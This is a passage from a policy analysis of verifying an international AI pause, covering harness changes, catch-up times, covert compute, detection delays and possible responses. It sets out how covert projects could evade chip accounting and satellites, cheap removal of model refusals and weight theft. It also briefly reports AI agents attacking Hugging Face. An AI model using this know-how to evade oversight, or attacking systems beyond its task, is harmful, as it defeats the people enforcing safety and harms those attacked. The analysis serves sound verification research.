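**Unchanged weights in a new harness.** The three rules have almost nothing to measure when only the harness changes. The MIRI draft's definition of methods for creating frontier models excludes methods that don't change the weights, such as prompting. Scher and colleagues warn that an invention that made much better use of inference could threaten the whole agreement, perhaps with little notice, and that controls on inference would be more invasive than controls on training.

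An earlier California bill would have covered harnesses. The California State Assembly's analysis defines a "post-training modification" as a change to the model's capabilities by any means, including access to tools or data and integration into other software. This definition would cover ARC Prize's adapter, but also a shop's connection of a model to its product list, and a regulator could not examine every change of that kind.

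For harnesses, it would be better to test capability directly and report the result in more than one of them, as ARC Prize now does. A common harness would let governments compare models, while the best available one would show what a violator could get from the same weights. Each of Astra's best runs cost less than $30,000, which is little compared with the cost of training. Governments would need to repeat the tests as harnesses improve, even for models whose weights haven't changed in years. They would also have to set the permitted score well below the level they fear, because the harness alone added 37 points to Astra's score and would have left no time to react.

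## How long a follower or a covert project needs to catch up

During a pause, the leader stays at a fixed level, and anyone who keeps working gets closer to that level every month. Catch-up time is how long a follower needs to reach it. It is easily confused with the raw lead, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level.

If a follower's best model is as good as the one the leader had six months ago, the raw lead is six months. If the leader stops today, the follower will catch up in six months only if it improves as fast as the leader did over that period. It will take longer if it has fewer chips or has relied on the leader's ideas, and less time if the leader's published methods let it skip most of the experiments.

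The follower may be a rival country's open program or a covert project, which hides its AI development from the parties entitled to monitor it. Verifiers worry most about covert projects, but nearly all the data on catch-up times come from companies that work in the open.

### What the observed lags measure

The best-documented raw lead is that of closed models over open-weight ones. Epoch AI measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. It found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points.

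To measure such a lag, an analyst finds the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model and counts the months between their releases. *How far do open weights trail the frontier?* charts the Epoch index this way. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applies the method to a different index, from Artificial Analysis. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 there, matching GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long GLM-5.2's makers would need to gain the other nine points.

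The lag also depends on the skill. On AISI's hacking tests, it was four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

Public tests may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This is probably because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. The private results may exaggerate the gap, though, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a poor setup there can lower the scores.

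The lag has also changed over time. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a test of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, found that open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first capable open-weight reasoning model, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. A negotiator who had relied on the GPT-4 figure would have expected a much longer lag.

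These lags describe companies that hire openly, buy or rent large clusters and can learn from a leader that is still advancing, so they don't estimate what a covert project would need. A covert project would have fewer chips and people, and during a pause it would have no new leading models to learn from. The lags also cover only the time between release dates, so they leave out any lead a laboratory holds in unreleased models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

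These figures are still useful for estimating where a covert project would start. Anyone can download the best open-weight model, so by these estimates a project that began today would start roughly four to seven months behind the public frontier. The figures don't measure how long it would then take to catch up.

### Why a stopped leader can stay ahead for longer

The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, estimates in *How to pace the US frontier* that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. This widely used estimate is longer than the raw American lead, which the project puts at about four to eight months, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

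Gan turns this reasoning into a formula. Let *G* be the capability gap between leader and follower. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount *a* each month. The follower also learns from the leader, which closes a fixed share *δ* of whatever gap remains, since a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Once the leader stops, the gap changes at the rate

d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + *δG*).

If the gap was *G*₀ when the leader stopped, then after *t* months it is

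*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/*δ*) e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

*T* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *u*), where *u* = *δG*₀/*a*.

Here *u* compares what the follower was learning from the leader with what it was discovering itself. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, it was moving at *a* + *δG*₀ a month, so the raw lead was *G*₀/(*a* + *δG*₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives

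(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*,

which is always greater than 1 and grows with *u*. The more a follower depended on the leader, the more it slows down when the leader stops.

In a hypothetical example, one unit of capability is the amount the follower gained each month before the halt, with 0.2 coming from its own research and 0.8 from the leader. The follower is six units behind when the halt begins.

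| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from the leader | Total monthly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3.8 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 8.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 12.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The follower needs about twelve months to close a raw lead of six months. It closes the first half of the gap in under four months, but the second half takes more than eight.

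This result is not independent evidence for a twelve-month catch-up time, because Gan assumed that time. He took both it and the raw lead from the AI Futures Project, whose figures are judgments for a scenario, and calculated the share of progress that the follower must have drawn from the leader. Nobody has measured this share. The calculated share is 80% for a raw lead of six months, 94% for four months and 58% for eight. The fuller version of his model, in which computing power grows and better AI speeds up research, gives 81% for the six-month lead.

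How long a follower needs to catch up when the leader pauses depends heavily on how much of its progress comes from the leader and how much computing power it has. In the fuller model, a follower that is six months behind and gets 41% of its progress from the leader catches up in 7.6 months. A follower that gets nothing from the leader needs six months, or 4.4 if it also has as much computing power as the leader. All of these followers start six months behind, so an observer who knew only the lag couldn't tell whether a follower would need twelve months or less than five to catch up during a pause.

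In the model, halving the rate at which knowledge reaches the follower lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Better security for algorithms might slow the flow of knowledge, and controls on chips might slow the follower's research. A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it still advances at least as fast as the follower's own research, which is 0.2 units a month in the example above.

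Gan's follower is a national program working at full speed. A covert project would have much less computing power. Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace, so a project with 1% of the follower's computing would do its own research at a tenth of the speed. If it still learned from the leader at the same rate as the follower, the catch-up time in the simple example would rise from 12 months to about 28. The actual time may be longer, because a project that learns how a leading model works still needs enough chips to train one.

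All these figures would be far too long if a follower stole the leader's weights. The formula is based on knowledge arriving gradually, but theft would close the whole gap at once. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against theft by other governments. It argues that slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead.

### How fast the computing requirement falls

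Another way to estimate catch-up time is from the amount of computing needed to reach a given capability. That amount falls as developers find more efficient algorithms, a trend that Barnett (2025) and others call algorithmic progress. A covert project with a fixed stock of chips therefore needs less time to reach that capability if it starts later.

Estimates of how fast the requirement falls differ widely.

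| Estimate | Fall per year | Time for the requirement to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's figure for better algorithms | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| A higher estimate | 6 times | 4.6 months |
| Catch-up progress, low | 16 times | 3 months |
| Catch-up progress, high | 60 times | 2 months |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's figure covers gains from better algorithms. Catch-up progress is how much less computing later developers need to match a level someone else has already reached. It makes sense that the catch-up figure is higher, because later developers can copy the leader's methods, use better data and train on a stronger model's answers.

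The high rates of catch-up progress may not apply to a covert project trying to reach a paused frontier, even though it would also be matching a known level. Those rates come from a period in which leaders kept releasing better models and many companies were publishing improvements. If a pause stopped both, the rate would probably fall.

### Ten thousand hidden chips

Consider a covert project with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. It wants to repeat the largest training run known as of September 2025, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the usual formula for training time, this arithmetic example gives

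5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 126 million seconds,

or about four years.

Now suppose the project waits two years while algorithms improve. If the computing required falls threefold a year, the run needs a ninth as much and takes about 162 days. If it falls sixfold a year, the run needs one thirty-sixth as much and takes about 41 days. Without any improvement, the same chips would take four years, so the length of the run depends heavily on a rate that experts dispute and that the pause itself would change.

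Waiting two years is not the fastest plan. The table applies the same trade-off that limits ordinary companies' training runs, and assumes that the project can't get new chips or change its algorithm once the run begins.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Run length after a two-year wait | Best time to start | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | Now | 48 months |
| 3 times | 162 days | After 16 months | 27 months |
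| 6 times | 41 days | After 13 months | 20 months |
| 16 times | 6 days | After 10 months | 15 months |
| 60 times | 10 hours | After 8 months | 11 months |

The last two rows show the risk of extending these rates. It is hard to believe that 10,000 H100s could train a model equal to the largest from 2025 in ten hours, even two years later, and nobody has shown that catch-up progress of 60 times a year can last that long.

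A violator might still wait longer than the fastest plan requires, to give monitors less time to find the training run. At the threefold rate, the fastest plan involves a run of about 11 months. A project that waited the full two years would finish about two months later but would train for only 162 days, about half as long. A rule against undeclared clusters would remove this advantage, because the breakout time would then start when the project hid its chips.

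The example leaves out experiments, which use most of the research computing at the companies Denain and Wu studied. If the final run were a fifth of the project's total computing, the project would take more than two years instead of 162 days. A project that could copy a published method would need far less computing.

Starting from downloaded weights could save a lot of time. A reinforcement learning run that uses as much compute as the K2 flagship's pretraining would take 12 to 50 days on 10,000 H100s, at the 5% to 20% of peak speed typical of such training. Such a run might not be enough to reach the frontier, since even Cursor has moved on to training a much larger model from scratch. Starting from downloaded weights is most promising for a project that needs one dangerous skill, provided that the skill suits reinforcement learning.

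### What a pause would change

A pause on training frontier models would not by itself stop research into efficiency. The AI Futures Project considers a simple form of pause in which companies must use all their computing to serve customers. They could no longer train frontier models, but their staff could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and the companies could generate training data to use after the pause. If these methods or data leaked, they would also help a covert project.

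Permitted safety research could add to this, because much of it also teaches people how to build better models. A ban on capabilities research would therefore not stop algorithmic progress entirely. In one of the AI Futures Project's proposals, companies must spend at least 25% of their computing on safety research. The group assumes that this would advance capabilities about as much as putting another 5% into capabilities research directly.

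Efficiency would probably improve more slowly in a strict pause than it does now, since researchers usually need experiments to learn whether an idea works. A covert project could run its own experiments, but with 10,000 chips it would have to choose between those and its main run. The threefold rate therefore seems a reasonable, cautious planning assumption for a strict pause. If a pause left research and publication free, the rate could be closer to today's higher estimates.

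Growth in computing power similarly shortens the time a follower needs to catch up, which leaves the leader less time to respond. Gan assumes that each country's stock of chips doubles every six months even while both comply with the agreement. A follower that broke the agreement after a year would then catch up in 8.6 months instead of 12, and one that broke it after two years would need 5.7 months.

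A covert project wouldn't automatically share in that growth. If an agreement tracks every new chip from the factory, the project has only the chips it hid at the start. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay AI far more capable than people until 2040, relies on this difference. According to a reply under the group's *Additional research for Plan A*, algorithms spread to covert projects but computing power doesn't. The plan therefore lets permitted AI improve mainly through more computing power and tightly limits progress in algorithms.

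The number of chips a project could hide at the start is uncertain. The AI Futures Project estimates that a well-run Chinese effort, beginning a year before the agreement, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% (80% interval) of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports a matching estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

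These percentages are small, but the stock of chips by then may be huge. *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the hidden project, before allowing for the chance that someone finds it. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips could in principle do the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about ten days. In practice, they would probably be spread across many sites, which would make it hard to train one model on all of them. The frontier at the start of such an agreement would also be well above that of 2025, so the project would need a larger run. Even so, negotiators should plan for a worst case of more than 10,000 chips.

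Tom Davidson, whom *Additional research for Plan A* cites, objects that the plan builds up a large stock of computing power that companies are not allowed to use for capabilities research but could quickly redirect to it if the agreement collapsed. A state that left openly would then have far more computing power than any covert project. The AI Futures Project accepts that an agreement could limit total computing power instead, which might also be easier to enforce.

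*AI 2040* would have countries make all AI research public during a pause, because openness makes verification easier and gives companies less reason to spend money on capabilities they would have to share. A covert project could also learn from the published research. Secrecy would slow it down but make declared research harder to check, so the case for openness depends on how well the agreement controls chips.

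Publication rules cannot remove existing open-weight models from circulation. A pause could forbid new releases, which would keep the best downloadable model at its present level. If companies could keep releasing weights, open-weight models might reach the paused frontier within months. A covert project would then start level with the leader and would need only the time to get from there to whatever the agreement was meant to prevent.

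## How soon monitors would notice each kind of violation

How quickly monitors notice a violation depends on what traces it leaves and who can see them. Construction of a large data center is visible to satellites for months, but a few hours of fine-tuning on a rented server leave almost nothing for outsiders to see. Researchers have mostly studied whether monitors could find such traces, and much less how soon they would, so estimates of detection delay usually rest on inference.

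*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organization RAND, separates two tasks. Monitors have to confirm that declared work is what the country claims it is, and that there is no undeclared work, either on spare capacity at a known data center or at a hidden one. The paper covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, which includes building a model and the largest modifications but not ordinary fine-tuning or misuse.

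### Missing chips

The earliest trace of a new model is usually an order for chips. New chips are fairly easy to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. If inspectors count chips when they leave the factory and again when they reach a registered data center, they will notice a shortfall from a diverted shipment when they next compare the counts, perhaps within weeks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey for MIRI, estimates that states could set up a register of chips' owners and locations in less than a year.

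Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI can trace 15.7 million to a specific company. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these chips too, which would leave something like a million unaccounted for.

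A million chips is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and there is no evidence that such a cluster exists. If each chip matched an H100 and all of them worked together at 40% of peak speed, a cluster of that size could repeat the largest training run known as of September 2025 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) in about 15 days.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI searched public sources for large data centers and found buildings that hold 15% of the world's chips, or about three million. Governments could find far more because they can demand sales records. If two cooperating governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, as Astral Codex Ten reports, only about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million would stay hidden. In a podcast summary of the same plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centers that countries could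 declare. These higher figures assume a well-run agreement, whereas Epoch AI's figure is what outsiders have already found.

### Buildings, cooling and power

A cluster turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so a large one needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts but needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 has no distinctive cooling.

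*How to Catch a GPU* rates three ways of spotting a site from outside, assuming nobody is trying to hide it. The table lists these ratings alongside the time each site would need for each of two training runs, if its chips were H100s running at 40% of peak speed. The smaller run is at the limit in the MIRI draft treaty, and the larger is the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run.

| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Satellites | Aircraft and drones | Electricity records | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
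|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Work | Work | Work | 7 hours | 146 days |
| 10,000 | Work | Work | Work partly | 3 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | Fail | Work partly | Work partly | 29 days | 40 years |
| 100 | Fail | Fail | Fail | 10 months | 400 years |

If an agreement bans only training runs as large as the biggest of 2025, any single site that satellites miss would train too slowly to be a concern. If it bans all runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a site with 1,000 chips could break the rule in a month without satellites identifying it, and several small sites training one model together could do so even faster. Strict limits on training therefore depend much more on chip accounting than loose ones do.

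The ratings for satellites rest on little data. They draw on a test of Joshua Clymer's program for classifying buildings in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that intelligence agencies may do better. But if a state is trying to hide a site, monitors can't fully rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

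The number of possible sites also affects how long a search takes. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If inspectors could rule out five a day, they would need up to nine months to check 1,325 sites and more than 16 years to check 30,000. These figures leave out factories, hospitals and other buildings with similar power use, which monitors would also have to rule out.

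Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic about looking for hidden buildings. They think it may work if monitors only have to find sites with more than about 50,000 chips, but they would rather track the chips from the factory onward. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, however, concludes that a combination of methods would make it "highly unlikely" that a secret training operation spread across many sites could stay hidden. Even if monitors would almost certainly find a project eventually, it could still finish before they did.

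A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* suggests watching for longer waits for generators and transformers, which could mean that a state is diverting them to a hidden project. This could give early warning, but ordinary demand for data centers also lengthens these waits, so longer waits alone would hardly convince anyone.

### People who know

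A frontier project needs engineers, builders and managers, any of whom might reveal a violation. Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose depend on such people. Whistleblower programs give them a protected way to report violations, inspectors can interview them and look for inconsistencies, and intelligence agencies can recruit them or intercept their messages.

These methods need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. Much depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exposure that year would be 87% for a project with 200 people and 18% for one with 20. People don't decide independently, and a state could choose staff it trusts, so the chance for a 200-person project may be well below 87%.

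*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but will also fill the world with false information, making human sources more valuable. AI could also help a state predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate. If both happen, monitors would rely more on human sources but have more difficulty reaching them.

### Forbidden work at a declared site

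At a declared site, monitors know where the chips are but need to find out what the chips are being used for. Inspections of these sites can start without new technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count a random sample of the declared chips and leave cameras behind.

A fairly small sample can reveal a large diversion. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips, but 1,000 of them are missing. If inspectors choose 300 chips at random from the register and ask to see them, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 chips are missing, they need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Since 1,000 H100s could do a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, a monthly visit might come just after the run has finished. Cameras can reveal a removal between visits if someone watches the footage and the operator can't tamper with it.

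Chips can stay in place and still do forbidden work, so monitors also need compute accounting. The operator records every job, and monitors check that the records are true and cover nearly all the available chip-hours, since any unrecorded hours could have gone to a forbidden run. Monitors can check a record by rerunning part of the declared job on a separate cluster that both sides trust and comparing the results.

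Monitors need such accounts to be very accurate to enforce a low limit. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If 2% are unaccounted for, the chips could have done about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in those hours at 40% of peak speed, nearly as much as pretraining the K2 flagship took. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, monitors would have to account for more than 99% of the month's chip time. The accounts could be much less accurate under a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, since a run of that size would occupy the whole site for almost five months.

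Monitors might also want to check only totals, such as the FLOP behind a model or the share of computing used for training. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expresses doubt that such totals are enough on their own. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be hard to identify jobs from power use alone if a state were trying to mislead monitors. Some training also looks enough like ordinary use to weaken workload checks.

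A more promising method limits the connections between groups of chips. When many chips train one model together, they must repeatedly exchange updates that can be as large as the model, whereas a written answer takes only a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. For a model the size of the K2 flagship, one exchange of 758 gigabytes would take more than an hour and a half at one gigabit a second, and training needs many thousands of exchanges. The groups could still answer customers' questions but could hardly train a large model together.

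This limit works against building large models but much less well against modifying them, because one group of 128 H100s could fine-tune a model in minutes. The same group could also reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself, though that would take about 230 days. New training methods that exchange less data would also weaken the limit.

The next table, based mainly on the assessment by Baker and colleagues, shows what each of the six layers could establish and how ready each layer is.

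| Layer | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which models, data and programs the chips ran | Some features exist, but their security against states is unproven |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data traffic fits the declared work | Needs development, though some versions could fit existing chips |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether declared jobs account for all the work done | Needs development and separate trusted clusters |
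| Whistleblower programs | Violations that insiders know about and report | Ready to set up |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies in what insiders tell inspectors | Needs little preparation |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites as well as forbidden work at known ones | Already in use |

Several independent layers can make up for one another's weaknesses. If each had a 20% chance of revealing a violation in time, all six together would have a 74% chance. But the same circumstance can weaken several layers at once. For example, a small, loyal staff makes both interviews and whistleblower programs less useful.

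Estimates of when the technical layers could be ready range from about one to five years. Scher and Thiergart expect chips secure enough to report their own location to be at least two years away, and replacing most existing chips to take more than a year after that. A device that technicians attach to existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Astral Codex Ten, discussing the AI Futures Project's plan, estimates that monitoring technology is one to two years away. The blog's author contributed to the plan and has recommended grants to groups building the technology, so he may lean optimistic. Harack and colleagues give the five-year estimate.

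The lower estimates probably cover a working device, while the five years would also cover testing, installation and getting rival states to trust the result. Cost seems a smaller problem. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars and add about 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data center. Until this hardware exists, an agreement would depend mostly on inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could count a state's refusal of an inspection as a violation, so that other governments could respond without first proving what the state was hiding.

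### How long a covert project could stay hidden

The best-known figures for a covert project come from AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's scenario. They cover how many chips a state could hide and how long it would then need, but not how soon others would find the project. AI 2040 estimates that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing without unambiguous evidence emerging, assuming the United States carries out the plan competently. American officials might suspect a diversion long before they had such evidence, but they would have to decide whether to act on a suspicion.

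According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project with the hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Plan A*, a follow-up post by the group, assumes that with a tenth of the computing for research, a period of very rapid AI progress would unfold about six times as slowly (80% interval 3.5 to 8), which helps explain the delay. If the same factor applied to the next tenfold cut, a hidden project with a hundredth of the computing would need about 36 years to make the progress a leading project made in one, or 12 to 64 years at the ends of the interval.

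That extrapolation is crude, partly because a hidden project could also learn from public research. The AI Futures Project writes that its team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. The estimate of a decade also depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If it forbids a training run as large as the biggest of 2025, monitors have only days to find the project after the run begins, because the hidden chips could in principle finish it in about ten days. Monitors may have years if the agreement is only meant to prevent the decisive advantage.

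The time available makes a great difference to how good monitoring has to be. Suppose monitors have the same chance, *p*, of finding a project each month. Their chance of finding it within *n* months is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If monitors had a 2% chance of finding a covert AI project each month, they would have a 91% chance of finding it within ten years, but only a 13% chance within seven months. For a 90% chance within seven months, they would need a 28% chance each month. In practice the monthly chance would change, for example if a project became easier to find as it hired more people. Nobody has measured this chance for a covert AI project.

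### Altered models

The evidence of a modification depends on how the violator got the model. If someone steals a closed model's weights, the company may notice unusual access or an unusually large outgoing transfer. These records belong to the company, so outsiders may not learn of the theft for a long time. The report that TIME covered describes an attack on an unnamed American technology company in which intruders stole intellectual property from an AI data center. The researchers learned of the attack by talking to security officials and data center operators.

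Limits on outgoing traffic give the company longer to notice a theft, because the intruder has to stay undetected until the copying is done. Astral Codex Ten describes data centers with connections so slow that copying a model's weights would take decades. Making the copying take even one decade for the K2 flagship would mean limiting the thief to about 19 kilobits a second.

Distillation instead leaves records of large numbers of requests to the teacher model. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all reported such distillation of their models, according to America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. The institute is an advocacy group, and the companies have an interest in the matter.

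Its account of DeepSeek's R1 suggests that suspicion can come too late. When DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, Western commentators began to ask how it had made such a strong model. Reports soon followed that OpenAI had found evidence of distillation, and a US House committee published its findings in mid-2025. If the accusation is right, the distillation was already finished when the public first suspected it, though OpenAI may have suspected it earlier.

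Fine-tuning a downloaded model may leave no early evidence. Many people download open-weight models for lawful reasons, so a download reveals little about intent. Removing a model's refusals also takes far too little computing for satellites or chip registries to detect. In most cases, monitors would learn of the change only if someone disclosed it, the altered model appeared in public, or someone used the model to cause harm.

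Inspectors could notice a violation sooner at a declared site. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that developers register a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights, for every version of a model. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but changing any weight changes the code. If inspectors compared the running model's fingerprint with the register each day, they would notice an unregistered change within a day.

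The proposal would also require developers to register harnesses and to get approval before using a system, even inside their own company. But a register shows only that something has changed, so inspectors would still have to test the new version for forbidden capabilities and confirm that it was the version the developer was using.

### Forbidden use

A company that hosts a model can automatically flag a single dangerous request within seconds. Recognizing a pattern of harmless-looking requests takes longer, and so does deciding which alarms are real. If a service handled 100 million requests a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, its staff would have 10,000 false alarms to review every day. Convincing evidence of misuse might therefore take days to gather, even if the first alarm came within seconds.

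An outside regulator would usually learn of the misuse later than the company, unless the company had to report it. If the violator is the company or its own government, monitors may not be able to see the company's records of requests and answers, even if those records are complete.

When someone uses downloaded or stolen weights on private machines, monitors have to look for effects in the world, and how soon these appear depends on the harm. A supplier might become suspicious weeks before a virus was ready, but an intruder who only copies data from a company's network could go unnoticed for months. A government that uses a model to identify dissidents might leave no sign except an unexplained rise in arrests, and monitors would depend mainly on someone inside the government to report it.

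Scher and Thiergart see one way to monitor all use of a model, which is to keep its weights in a secure data center and watch the center closely. This would give monitors early evidence of violations, but it can't work for a model whose weights are already public.

None of the delays below comes from a controlled test. Those marked "estimated" are inferences from the figures and methods above.

| Act | Typical evidence | Earliest sign | Plausible detection delay | Basis |
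|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a model in a large new data center | Chip orders, construction, cooling, power | A chip order or land clearing | Weeks to months | Estimated |
| Building a model at an existing hidden site with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents | Missing chips, cooling, staff | A gap in chip accounts | Months to years | Unknown, and the range is a guess |
| Building a model at a hidden site with 1,000 or fewer | Missing chips, staff | A gap in chip accounts or an informant | Possibly longer than the run | Unknown |
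| Forbidden training at a declared site | Job records, network traffic, power use | A mismatch in the accounts | About a month with monthly checks, once reliable methods exist | Estimated |
| Distilling a hosted model | Account records, the student's answers | An unusual volume of requests | Days to months; in the DeepSeek case, public suspicion came after release | Estimated; timing of public suspicion known from one alleged case |
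| Stealing weights | Access records, outgoing traffic | An unusual transfer | Minutes to months | Estimated |
| Fine-tuning downloaded weights | Almost none until someone uses or releases the model | An informant or the altered model | Often longer than the modification | Unknown |
| Changing a harness at a declared site | Registered software, test results | A mismatch with the register | About a day with daily checks | Estimated |
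| Misusing a hosted model | Account records, requests, answers | A flagged request | Seconds for an alarm, perhaps days for convincing evidence | Estimated |
| Misusing a model on private machines | Purchases, victims' reports, insiders | A suspicious purchase or the first harm | Hours to years, depending on the use | Unknown |

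## Whether a response can arrive in time

A violation can continue after a government has convincing evidence of it. The government can respond by asking for an explanation, sending inspectors, ordering a shutdown, imposing sanctions, restarting its own AI program or sabotaging the violator's. There seem to be no published measurements of how fast any of these would work against an AI project, so the speeds in this table are rough estimates based on how each response works and on a few similar cases.

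| Response | Plausible speed | What it can achieve | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Days to weeks | Clears up a false alarm | Warns a guilty party |
| Inspection | About a day, if both sides have agreed on access | Confirms or dispels a suspicion | Exposes unrelated secrets |
| Shutdown order | Hours to carry out, perhaps weeks to obtain | Stops work at a known site | Has little force outside the government's territory |
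| Sanctions | Months to years | Cut off new chips and money | Leave existing chips running |
| Restarting a paused program | Days to months | Keeps the compliant country ahead | Revives the race |
| Sabotage | Minutes to weeks, after long preparation | Delays the project | Could start a war |

### Inquiries, inspections and shutdown orders

An inquiry takes little effort and can clear up a misunderstanding before anyone makes an accusation, but it also gives a guilty party time to hide the evidence or finish the work. Even companies with no reason to mislead each other can be slow to work out what happened. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI, not yet knowing that the agents were its own. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*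 reports that OpenAI realized this three or four days later. By then it was asking for help to revoke some Hugging Face credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

Inspections go faster if the parties settle the terms in advance. In the agreement that War on the Rocks considers, a joint technical body would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request "managed access" if something looked wrong. Managed access usually means inspectors see enough to settle the question while the host shields unrelated secrets. The parties would also agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on the consequences, so they wouldn't have to negotiate these terms during a crisis.

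Nuclear inspectors working under the Additional Protocol usually give 24 hours' notice. The same notice would hardly matter for a five-month training run, but someone fine-tuning a model could finish and move the weights before the inspectors arrived.

The main objection to inspections is that they reveal too much. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors may need to see how the chips connect, how busy they are and what they are computing. This could show a rival how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and which sites do national security work. In work that War on the Rocks discusses, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses. A government worried about this may dispute each request for access, which would delay the response further.

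A shutdown order can take effect quickly once it reaches someone who will obey it. OpenAI began revoking affected credentials on July 19, the same day it identified an attack on its systems. But a regulator first needs legal authority and enough evidence to justify the order, and the company may challenge it in court. Another state can simply refuse. Shutting down a data center also doesn't affect copies of the weights that have already left it.

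### Sanctions and restarting a paused program

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a powerful state could use sanctions to cut off the supply of the best AI chips for months or even years, because the supply chains are fragile. This would hurt a project that was still collecting chips, but one that already had enough could finish a five-month training run, so sanctions would mostly limit its next model. The threat of sanctions may still deter a country that expects to need more chips later.

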